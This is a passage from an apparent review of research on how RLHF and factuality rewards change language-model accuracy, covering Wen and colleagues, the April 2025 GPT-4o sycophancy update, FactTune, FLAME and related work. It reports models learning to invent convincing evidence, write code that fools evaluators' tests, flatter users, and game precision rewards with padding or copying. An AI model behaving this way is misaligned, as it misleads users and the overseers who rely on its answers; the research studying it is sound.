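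Wen and colleagues trained the models with PPO. For the questions, they trained a general reward model on votes from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one on people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages.

The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, human evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The results of this check correlated at 0.59 with human evaluators' verdicts, which correlated at 0.63 with one another.

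For the final evaluation, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know which model had produced an answer. The study sampled 250 questions for each task.

| Measure | Passages, general reward | Passages, task-specific reward | Programs, two-test reward |
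|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs, although people approved of the answers more often. The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct, rose. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both models got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed cannot explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

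The evaluators' written reasons help explain these results. Both the SFT and RLHF models made up evidence, but the SFT model's made-up evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, the made-up evidence was more convincing and the arguments were more consistent.

The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Its wrong programs often passed those tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the SFT model's program. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort does not explain their errors.

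Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, which they gave only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test in the dataset. People judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false-positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. The same training method improved correctness when the reward measured it, so the earlier failures probably came from the reward.

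The perfect-reward run also shows that human evaluators can fail to recognize a real improvement. On the passage questions, the reward did not depend on the quality of the argument, so the model was not trained to explain its correct answers well. Evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and marked themselves as unsure.

The main experiment used only two small models, and its evaluators had about three minutes, while reading a whole QuALITY passage at an ordinary pace would take about fifteen. The programming run is also less surprising than the other two, because the model could earn its reward by passing two simple tests, so training was unlikely to teach it much more than that. The study is strong evidence that RLHF can make wrong answers more persuasive when people cannot check them properly, but weaker evidence about what happens when they can.

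### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which by the company's count had 500 million weekly users. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

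OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included changes to the model's memory of past conversations and to how fresh its data was. OpenAI believed that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, which probably amplified the problem.

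The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong.

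This is OpenAI's early account of its own mistake, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI also published no measure of factual accuracy before and after the update. The case is better evidence that training on user approval can reward undue agreement than that it makes factual answers worse. It is also a reason not to treat all feedback alike, since OpenAI said that another reward had been limiting the undue agreement.

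### Better raters, tools and more time

One response to these findings is to use better-informed raters. Hosking and colleagues found almost five times as many factual errors in ordinary answers as their crowdworkers did, so careful readers can catch much of what crowdworkers miss. They recommend using a selected group of trained, well-motivated raters, or several raters for each answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found differences between datasets that also suggest the choice of raters and instructions matters, though the datasets' different questions and answers may explain part of the contrast.

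In the programming experiment, evaluators accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained with human feedback, even though they had Python experience. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill, so their study cannot show how much it would help to use more skilled evaluators. Specialists such as physicians may notice errors that these evaluators would miss.

Tools for checking have a similarly mixed record. Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers who marked errors to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but the crowdworkers still missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found. The pay rates suggest that a typical crowdworker spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers, which left little time for searching. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues could run code, but their tests were too simple to expose many faults. AI tools that criticise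 an answer or generate test cases might help, although Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested such tools on subtle, misleading errors.

Giving human judges more time seems a more obvious remedy for the passage questions, and the evidence does not rule it out. The false-positive rate rose by 24 points even though the people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. But those people had judged arguments by humans and GPT-4, so they had no chance to reject the new arguments that the model learned to write during reinforcement learning. The evaluators who did see the new arguments had only three minutes.

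The results with the perfect reward on the passage questions are better evidence for giving people time to read. QuALITY's correct answers come from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit, so the reward that improved correctness was also a form of human judgement. It scored only the model's choice of answer, so a persuasive argument could not increase the reward.

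## The case that the choice of reward decides the outcome

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the same training method made wrong answers more persuasive when the rewards were imperfect, and made the model correct more often when it was rewarded for correct answers. Researchers who hold the third view conclude from such results that reinforcement learning produces more of whatever the reward measures and has no tendency of its own towards truth or falsehood. On this view, a developer who wants accurate answers has to find a way to measure accuracy.

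The optimal-policy formula supports the basic point. In the ibuprofen example, a reward that favoured fluency cut the share of true answers from 60% to 17% with β at 0.25. Suppose a pharmacist scores the answers instead, and gives the true one 1 point and the false one 0. With the same β, the share of true answers becomes

0.6·e^4 / (0.6·e^4 + 0.4) = 32.76 / 33.16 ≈ 99%.

A training run needs scores for many thousands of answers, more than an expert such as a pharmacist has time to check. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier project in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Most researchers who reward accuracy therefore score answers automatically, and their results depend on how closely those scores match the truth.

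### Separate rewards for separate faults

Researchers can also keep the human judges and ask them a more specific question. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had workers mark faults in answers as well as compare them. Each question came with passages containing the relevant information, and a small SFT model wrote the answers. Workers highlighted irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. In the remaining text, they highlighted facts that the passages contradicted or did not support. They also noted missing information. Marking the faults took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers, whereas writing a good answer takes about fifteen.

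Each type of mark trained its own reward model. The relevance model scores every sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons) as +1 if it detects no fault and −1 otherwise. The factual model does the same for whole sentences. The completeness model gives one score to the finished answer, since missing information has no location in the text. PPO multiplies each score by a weight and adds it to the reward at the end of the text it covers. The usual weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual errors and 0.3 for completeness.

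Suppose an answer about warfarin contains the sentence "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, and it first went on sale in 1969", and the passages support both halves. The first half receives 0.3 for relevance, the second half receives -0.3, and the whole sentence receives 0.5 for factual accuracy. Training can therefore discourage the detail about 1969 without discouraging the warning about bleeding.

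For comparison, Wu and colleagues also ran ordinary RLHF on preferences from the same workers. People then marked faults in the models' answers to 200 test questions. Ordinary RLHF greatly reduced factual errors compared with the SFT model but produced more irrelevant and repetitive text. The fine-grained version reduced factual errors further without adding irrelevant text. Workers also rated it better overall than ordinary RLHF in 30.5% of comparisons and worse in 24.5%, even though ordinary RLHF was trained on such overall judgements. Ordinary RLHF probably did worse partly because of its reward model, which predicted workers' preferences only 57.2% of the time. The fine-grained version's completeness model ranked pairs correctly 70.9% of the time.

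The researchers then changed the weight on relevance and left the other two alone.

| Weight on relevance | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-sentences without a relevance fault | 63.7% | 51.3% | 42.5% |
| Sentences without a factual fault | 76.0% | 81.6% | 86.0% |
| Completeness score | −0.23 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Halving the weight on relevance while keeping the weight on facts the same made the answers 46% longer and raised the share of sentences without a factual fault by ten percentage points. Wu and colleagues think the relevance reward discourages the model from using background material in the passages, which leads it to invent more. When they removed the factual reward, the model answered directly but hallucinated a lot. When they removed the relevance reward instead, it copied long stretches of the passages, and its answers grew by about 75%.

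The percentages in the table may overstate the effect because they come from the same reward models used in training, although 24 of 30 examples read by hand showed the same pattern. The workers also judged facts only against the supplied passages, so this part of the study measures faithfulness to those passages. It shows that a developer can trade relevance against faithfulness by adjusting a weight, but it doesn't test answers that a model gives from memory.

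### Turning fact-checks into preference pairs

Tian and colleagues studied answers that a model gives from memory, and they used no human preference labels. In their method, FactTune, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model writes ten short biographies of each person on a list, or six answers to each of a set of medical questions. GPT-3.5 splits each text into single claims, an automatic check scores each claim, and the average is the text's score. In each pair of texts written for the same prompt, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred answer, so ten biographies yield up to 45 pairs. DPO then trains the model on these pairs as if people had chosen between them.

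The researchers tried two kinds of check. FActScore looks for support in Wikipedia, while the other uses the model's own confidence and needs no reference text. For the claim that the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1955, for example, GPT-3.5 writes the question "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?" and a Llama model answers it 20 times. If 14 answers give 1955 and six give 1953, the claim scores 0.7, the share of the most common answer. The second check relies on the assumption behind Schulman's argument, that a model has usable information about what it knows.

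The table shows results for Llama 2 on people and medical conditions that the training data did not include. Llama-2-Chat is the version that Meta trained with RLHF on human preferences.

| Model | Biographies: correct / wrong claims per answer | Share correct | Medical: correct / wrong claims per answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.5 / 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 62.7% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 21.4 / 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 61.9% |
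| FactTune, model's confidence | 11.7 / 3.5 | 78.3% | 12.9 / 5.3 | 70.6% |
| FactTune, Wikipedia | 19.3 / 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 80.9% |

In the final results of Tian and colleagues, FactTune cut the error rate of Llama-2-Chat by about half. Their abstract gives reductions of 53% on biographies and 50% on medical questions. The medical figure matches the table, where the error rate falls from 38.1% to 19.1%, but the table's biography error rate falls from 22.6% to 12.0%, a reduction of 47%. In an earlier version with smaller test sets, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reported reductions of 58% and 40%.

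Llama-2-Chat is a strong baseline but an uneven comparison, because Meta trained it for general conversation, while FactTune was trained on the same two kinds of prompt used in the test. The SFT model was trained on them too, so it is a better baseline for measuring what the factual reward added. FactTune beat it by 19 points on biographies and 18 on medical questions. When the researchers applied FactTune to Llama-2-Chat, the gains shrank to about five points on each task. When they trained Llama-2-Chat on one task and tested it on the other, it gained about two points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to depend on training with a particular kind of text.

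The confidence check helped in both fields without consulting any source, which is good evidence for Schulman's assumption. But on biographies, the model became more accurate partly by stating fewer facts, and its correct claims fell from 13.5 to 11.7 per answer. The Wikipedia check raised the number of correct claims, but GPT-4 rated the resulting texts more fluent than the SFT model's in only 33% of comparisons.

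### When precision is the whole reward

FactTune's preference pairs are fixed in advance, but in online reinforcement learning the model can adapt its answers to any weakness in the reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026; first released in August 2025) studied the effects of using a factual check as the reward in online reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues began with a problem in reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before answering. On six sets of questions that call for long answers, 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims were supported, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model not trained to reason this way. Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 38.3%, and its counterpart Qwen 2.5 scored 51.4%. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning had targeted mathematics and programming and neglected facts. That would fit the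 view that the choice of reward decides the outcome, but the models in each pair differ in more than the reward.

Factual precision is easy to exploit as a reward, because a model can score well by writing very little or by stating true things that nobody asked for. In an early experiment, researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

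Their reward therefore has three parts:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·J.

T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that have support, so the first part is close to precision. The second part rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each extra supported claim add less than the one before. J is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. This part is meant to keep answers relevant and useful. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1 instead.

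VeriScore, which resembles FActScore and uses web searches, then checks the claims. The original software took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training, so Chen and colleagues ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which omits PPO's value function. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, four in this case, and calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward.

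Averaged over the six datasets, precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 54.4% of comparisons. Precision rose on every dataset, by 19 to 33 points. The largest precision gain came on Factory, a set of especially hard questions, where GPT-4o slightly preferred the original model's answers.

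The most useful part of the study for the third view is a set of runs in which the researchers changed the reward.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
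| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Answers did not become less detailed when precision was the only reward. The "+ 1" in the formula may explain this, because it gives an answer with one true claim a score of only 0.5, while nine supported claims out of ten earn 0.82. When the rewards were precision and detail, with no check on relevance, the model had the highest precision of all versions but the judge's lowest win rate, because it padded its answers with general truths. Adding a relevance reward to precision lowered precision by less than two points, and Chen and colleagues used this combination, with no separate reward for detail, for their main model.

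A model trained with DPO matched the main model on precision, at 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%, about 17 points below the main model's. The main model was trained online, but the two also differed in reward, because the DPO pairs rewarded precision alone. GRPO with the same narrow goal reached a win rate of 43.5%, so about 11 of those 17 points probably come from the relevance term rather than from the algorithm.

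An answer can be relevant and detailed but still leave out what matters. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) criticizes claim checkers in general for scoring what the model said and ignoring what a full answer should contain. It adds a list of expected content for each question, an approach close to the rubric rewards used in specialist fields.

### Rewarding what the model already knows

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) proposed another way to reward coverage. They wanted to train a model to state more of the facts it has already learned and make fewer claims beyond them, without searching for evidence at every step.

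The searching happens in advance. The pretrained model writes eight answers to each of about 13,000 prompts, and other models extract the claims and look them up in a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. Each claim gets one of three labels: supported, refuted, or not enough information. The supported claims, minus duplicates and minor points, form a checklist of about 11 facts for each prompt. Supported and refuted claims are also used to train a truthfulness reward model to score new claims between 0 and 1 without looking anything up.

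Suppose a checklist has ten facts, and an answer states six of them correctly, contradicts two and omits two. Its recall is 6/10, or 0.6. Its precision on the checklist is 6/8, or 0.75, because omitted facts don't count. Suppose also that the truthfulness model, which scores every claim in the answer, including those not on the checklist, gives an average of 0.8. Li and colleagues got their preferred balance with weights of 0.25 for recall, 0.25 for precision and 0.5 for truthfulness, which gives this answer 0.15 + 0.19 + 0.40 = 0.74. They also add a conventional preference reward with a weight of 0.1, and penalties for excessive length and bad formatting.

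This training raised the FActScore of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 46.8% to 61.2%. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for answers of several paragraphs, precision rose slightly, from 68.5% to 70.4%, while coverage rose from 61% to 78% of a target of 64 supported claims. Training the same starting model directly on FActScore raised its score to only 54.8% and reduced coverage on another test, LongWiki.

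When both methods started from an SFT model, direct training scored higher on its own measure, FActScore, with 57.6% against 55.7% for training with the checklist. But when GPT-4.1 judged LongFact answers for factuality and comprehensiveness, the directly trained model beat the SFT model only 29.6% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the model trained with the checklist.

Changing the reward weights had large effects here too, producing either a cautious model or a talkative one from the same data and algorithm. With the truthfulness reward alone, FActScore reached 69.6%, but coverage on LongWiki fell from 66% to 37% of its target and the win rate on Factory was 15.3%. With the checklist alone, the win rate on LongFact was 95.0%, but precision there was slightly lower than the untrained model's.

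With the checks prepared in advance, computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. This is about eight times faster, though the paper gives 5.4. The preparation takes 20 hours, but at these rates the time saved exceeds that after about 78 steps, and two passes over the prompts take just over 400. Later runs can reuse the same material.

The drawback is that the reward depends on what the pretrained model generated in its eight attempts. If none of them included the warning that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding when taken with warfarin, the checklist won't include it either, and an answer that leaves it out loses nothing on recall. Li and colleagues accept that their method cannot teach new facts and that gaps or errors in the model's knowledge may carry over. They expect the Wikipedia-trained truthfulness model to correct some errors, but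 it can't add a missing warning.

### Who checks the checker

These checks measure truth only indirectly, through agreement with a set of passages, Wikipedia, search results, or the model's other answers. How much this matters depends on whether a checker's mistakes are random or systematic. In the ibuprofen example, suppose the checker misjudges one answer in five at random. The true answer then scores 0.8 on average and the false one 0.2, and with β at 0.25 the optimal policy still gives the true answer 94% of the time. But if the checker always misjudges this interaction, perhaps because its source is out of date, the true answer scores 0 and the false one 1, and the true answer's share drops to 3%. A checker's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to train on.

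Real checkers make systematic mistakes. The factual reward model that Wu and colleagues trained classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, but it often misjudged sentences that paraphrased the passages. Training a model against such a checker therefore favours copying. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) identifies copying as a general way to exploit faithfulness rewards and reports that common defences only move the problem elsewhere. It also cites an earlier finding that, in AI search engines, more precise citations were associated with more copying and with answers that people found less useful.

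Claims that no source covers are harder to handle. Training on FActScore teaches a model to leave out claims that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even when they are true. Tian and colleagues limited their prompts to people and conditions with Wikipedia pages, and they warn that the method may not suit niche fields without good reference texts. Li and colleagues train their truthfulness model only on claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes, so the model has to extrapolate to the rest. The confidence check in FactTune needs no source, but it gives the highest score to a misconception that the model repeats in all 20 samples. The crucial advice for the patient on warfarin might be in a hospital protocol or a recent safety notice, and none of these checks would be reliable for that advice.

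A plain count also lets a model dilute its errors with easy true claims. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, argues that simply subtracting a hallucination penalty from the reward invites this in long answers. Its reward weights claims by how much information they carry, so redundant ones count for less. It also varies the hallucination penalty with the answer's score on the medical task. A claim's information content can still differ from its clinical importance, since a short statement about a dose can matter more than a paragraph about how the drug works.

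### Whether the gains hold under an independent judge

Tian and colleagues had people check 25 outputs from each of two Llama 1 models. In this check, FactTune raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 58.2% to 84.6%, about the same gain as FActScore had measured. On medical questions the share rose from 66.2% to 83.8%, a gain of 18 points compared with 27 under FActScore. The improvement is therefore not just an artifact of FActScore, though the sample is small. The evaluators used the same Wikipedia articles as FActScore, so they tested whether it applies Wikipedia correctly and could not detect errors in Wikipedia itself.

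The later studies have weaker checks. Chen and colleagues used different models for training and testing, but both stages relied on VeriScore's method, and they did no human validation because of the cost. Li and colleagues built their checklists and calculated FActScore from the same copy of Wikipedia, which probably favours their method on that test.

The most demanding test so far is an independent replication by Amatya, Setty and colleagues, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026). They rebuilt five methods for improving accuracy, including the one from Chen and colleagues, and could not reproduce any set of published results in full. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the results on two sets of long answers and two of short ones. No method did significantly better than the original model, except in two results on long answers.

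The replication seriously weakens confidence in the published gains, but it is weaker evidence against the method from Chen and colleagues in particular, because it ran that method for only a tenth of the published number of steps and trained a small add-on instead of the whole model. The reward stayed flat during training, so the run had hardly begun to optimise. Precision on one set of everyday factual questions rose from 61.9% to 64.7%, while the number of supported claims fell from 20.0 to 18.1. This limited training did not reproduce the large published gains, and it remains unclear whether a full run would. FactTune and the checklist method were not among the five tested.

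Amatya and colleagues also conclude that the reward matters more than the choice between online training and fixed pairs, because both kinds of method scored about the same. This agrees with the third view, but the similar scores are weak evidence because so few methods changed the model at all. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence from runs that used the same algorithm and training prompts. Changing only the reward in these runs made the win rate vary by 17 points.

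The replication also casts doubt on the measures. FActScore and VeriScore give credit for any supported claim, whether or not it answers the question. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by between 4 and 15 points for every method that wrote long answers. They also trained a model with the reward from Chen and colleagues, and 36% of the biographies it wrote contained supported but irrelevant claims. Changing the source of evidence, the AI judge or the number of claims expected in a full answer affected the scores more than any of the five training methods did.

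## What happens to error rates when preference training is added

Most developers train on general preferences rather than on a fact-checker's scores, and the evidence is mixed on whether this increases or reduces errors. After RLHF, InstructGPT invented more content on closed-domain tasks but did much better on TruthfulQA. Later comparisons of open models also conflict, partly because SFT changes a model's error rate too, sometimes by more than the preference stage does.

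### Training on text more accurate than the model's own

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) began with a small experiment on biographies. To get training text with fewer errors than the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 produced on its own, they gave the model retrieved passages while it wrote. This raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. They then trained copies of the model on biographies of 500 people and tested them, without retrieval, on 183 people.

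Two DPO runs used different kinds of preference pairs. In the first, the pairs were biographies the model wrote from memory, ranked by FActScore, as in FactTune. In the second, the preferred biography always came from the model with retrieval and the rejected one from the model without it.

| Training | FActScore | Correct / wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
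| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO on biographies from memory, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO towards biographies written with retrieval | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

In both SFT and DPO, training on the more accurate text produced the less accurate model. Lin and colleagues think the retrieved text contained facts the model had not learned, so training encouraged it to write about things it didn't know. The claim counts fit this explanation. After DPO towards retrieved text, the model made about 48 claims per biography, up from 36 before any training, but fewer of them were correct.

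A preference pair can teach a model to invent facts, much as the demonstrations Schulman warned about can. If the preferred answer gives an exact dose that the model never learned and the rejected one is vague, training favours exact figures, including invented ones. When the model wrote both answers from memory, the preferred one is more likely to contain facts the model can already state.

### What a model learns from unfamiliar facts

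Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this explanation more directly. They sorted trivia questions by how many times the pretrained Llama 2 model answered wrongly in 12 attempts. They expected that the model would learn a general response for training questions it could not connect to their answers, one that did reasonably well across all such questions, and that it would then give the same kind of response to new questions on unfamiliar subjects.

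Researchers ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on three versions of the data. When every training question came with its correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the researchers labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply instead. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model's use of the phrase no longer depended on how familiar the question was.

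PPO had a similar effect. On four-option multiple-choice questions, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess earned 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when the score for abstaining was also −3 and abstained when it was 0.

A reward model may also have to score claims about facts it has not learned. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models, both based on Llama 2, to score biographies and plot summaries. The training scores were computed with FActScore, adding 2 points for each correct claim and subtracting 3 for each wrong one. The first reward model was trained on texts by GPT-3.5, which can contain true claims that Llama 2 cannot verify. It greatly overestimated the scores of texts on unfamiliar subjects. The second was trained on Llama 2's own texts, in which claims about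 unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, and it did not overestimate the scores.

After PPO with the second reward model, the policy made fewer false claims than the SFT model and at least as many true ones. PPO with the first reward model produced about as many true claims but many more false ones. The result with the second reward model is a clear case of reinforcement learning reducing errors after SFT, although the labels came from an automatic check rather than people's preferences.

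The result also raises a problem for expert feedback. If a pharmacist prefers an answer because it gives a correct but obscure dose, a reward model that has not learned that dose may start to favour any exact dose. Kang and colleagues did not test human comparisons, but their experiment suggests that accurate labels are not enough if the reward model has not learned the facts behind them.

### General preferences and a 70-billion-parameter model

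In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues applied a standard training process to the largest Llama 2 model, starting with SFT on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. The SFT model then wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 further instructions and rated them itself, and the researchers turned these ratings into preference pairs for DPO. The preferences therefore came from AI and reflected how well each answer followed its instruction.

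The researchers measured win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, using a GPT-4 model to compare answers. They measured FActScore on the 183 biographies, on 241 AlpacaEval instructions that call for facts, and on FAVA, a set of 141 knowledge questions. The table gives each FActScore, followed by the average numbers of correct and wrong claims per answer.

| Measure | SFT | SFT and standard DPO | FLAME | Llama-2-Chat |
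|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against standard DPO | 27.1% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 66.2% |
| Biographies | 44.7 (21.1 / 26.8) | 42.3 (24.6 / 35.0) | 47.9 (25.9 / 28.5) | 33.2 (23.4 / 43.6) |
| AlpacaEval facts | 38.6 (16.7 / 29.0) | 41.6 (22.9 / 34.6) | 48.7 (24.1 / 25.5) | 39.3 (22.3 / 36.4) |
| FAVA | 54.4 (21.2 / 25.8) | 52.9 (28.1 / 26.8) | 58.9 (29.0 / 22.2) | 47.5 (28.0 / 31.3) |

Standard DPO made the model state more correct facts and more wrong ones on all three tests. On biographies it added 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 wrong ones, so about 70% of the extra claims were false. On FAVA it added 6.9 correct claims and 1 wrong one. FAVA's score still fell because it averages the share of correct claims in each answer, which gives a short answer as much weight as a long one. The share of correct claims across all answers combined rose from 45% to 51%.

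The reward favoured longer answers, but length alone does not explain these results. Answers grew by 64% on the AlpacaEval questions and 69% on FAVA, but by only 22% on biographies, where accuracy suffered most. Accuracy probably depends more on whether the model can add correct details. In examples from Lin and colleagues, a model trained with standard DPO wrote a detailed biography of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, with many false claims, while its details about the better-known actor Ji Sung were mostly correct.

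Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained on human preferences, won most comparisons with the standard DPO model but made 43.6 wrong claims per biography, the most of the four models. In the FactTune tests, though, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat wrote more accurate biographies than an SFT model did. The two research teams used different lists of people and different SFT models. Neither had the SFT model that Meta started from, so their results don't isolate the effect of Meta's preference training.

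FLAME changes both training stages, but only for instructions that call for facts. In SFT, it replaces the human-written answers to those instructions with answers from the pretrained model, prompted with five similar examples. It then adds DPO pairs in which the preferred answer has the larger share of correct claims, according to a retrieval-based checker. The researchers discarded any such pair whose answers differed by more than half a point on the five-point rating for following instructions, so that training for accuracy would not make the model less helpful.

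FLAME scored 5.6 points higher on biographies than the standard process and won 51.2% of comparisons against it. Most of the biography gain came from the new SFT data, which raised the score four points to 46.3 when used with standard DPO. The factual pairs added another 1.6 points. On the other two tests, the factual pairs contributed more than the SFT data did.

When given five example biographies, the pretrained model wrote more accurate biographies than any of the trained models, with a score of 53.1, but it made only about half as many claims as FLAME. Whether FLAME improved precision therefore depends on the baseline, since it was more precise than the standard SFT model but less precise than the pretrained model.

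### Five measures at each stage of training

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained models on human preferences and tested them after each stage. They started with four pretrained models, three Pythia and one Llama, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. Using Anthropic's public set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, they ran SFT on the preferred answers from about 100,000 pairs, then trained separate copies of each resulting model with PPO and DPO.

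| Measure | Stage with most of the change | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices on TruthfulQA | SFT | Down 25% |
| Agreement with stereotypes | SFT | Up 150% |
| Failure to recognise wrong actions | SFT, then further falls with PPO and DPO | Down from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO |
| Leaks of private information | PPO and DPO | Up 12% |
| Toxic language | Slight rise after SFT, then a fall | Negligible |

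The 25% fall in truthfulness appears to be relative, so a model that went from 40% to 30% correct would count as 25% worse. The paper calculates its ethics figure this way, reporting a fall from 56.8% to an average of 39.3%, on a measure where lower is better, as a 31% improvement. Truthfulness fell with both algorithms, but SFT caused most of the fall, so the study is weaker evidence against preference training than its title may suggest.

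The SFT result may have the same cause as the one in FLAME. A different language model wrote the preferred answers in Anthropic's data, so the models may have been training on facts they had not learned, though Li and colleagues did not test this. Some of the later decline could also come from answers in the wrong format. Models had to repeat the correct option, and the smallest pretrained model repeated one of the options only 91.8% of the time. The paper gives this rate only for the pretrained models.

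Two of the other measures may simply reflect a greater tendency to say "yes". In the stereotype test, models should disagree with biased statements, so "yes" is always the wrong answer. The ethics test asks whether an action is wrong, and since every action in it is, the correct answer is always "yes". Saying "yes" more often would therefore worsen a model's results on the first test and improve them on the second without any change in its moral judgement. Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains the greater agreement with stereotypes.

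The increase in privacy leaks is better evidence of harm from the preference stage. In this test, a user gives the model personal details, asks it to keep them private and then asks for them. PPO and DPO made the model more likely to reveal them. Li and colleagues attribute this to comparisons that reward compliance with the latest request. The leaks are a downside of training for helpfulness, but the details revealed are true, so the leaks have no direct bearing on factual accuracy.

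### Seven models that already followed instructions

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of further preference training on seven open models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. The preference pairs came from Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 comparisons by people and AI judges. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each answer as factual or hallucinated, and a language model made extra false answers by inserting two or three errors into correct ones.

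The researchers compared standard DPO with their own version, F-DPO, which makes two changes. The first, label flipping, swaps the two answers before training if the preferred one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. If both are factual or both are hallucinated, F-DPO keeps the original preference.

The second change is a margin. Let m be how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus how much it has raised that of the rejected one. Standard DPO's loss for a pair is −log σ(βm). When the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated, F-DPO uses

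loss = −log σ(β(m − λ)),

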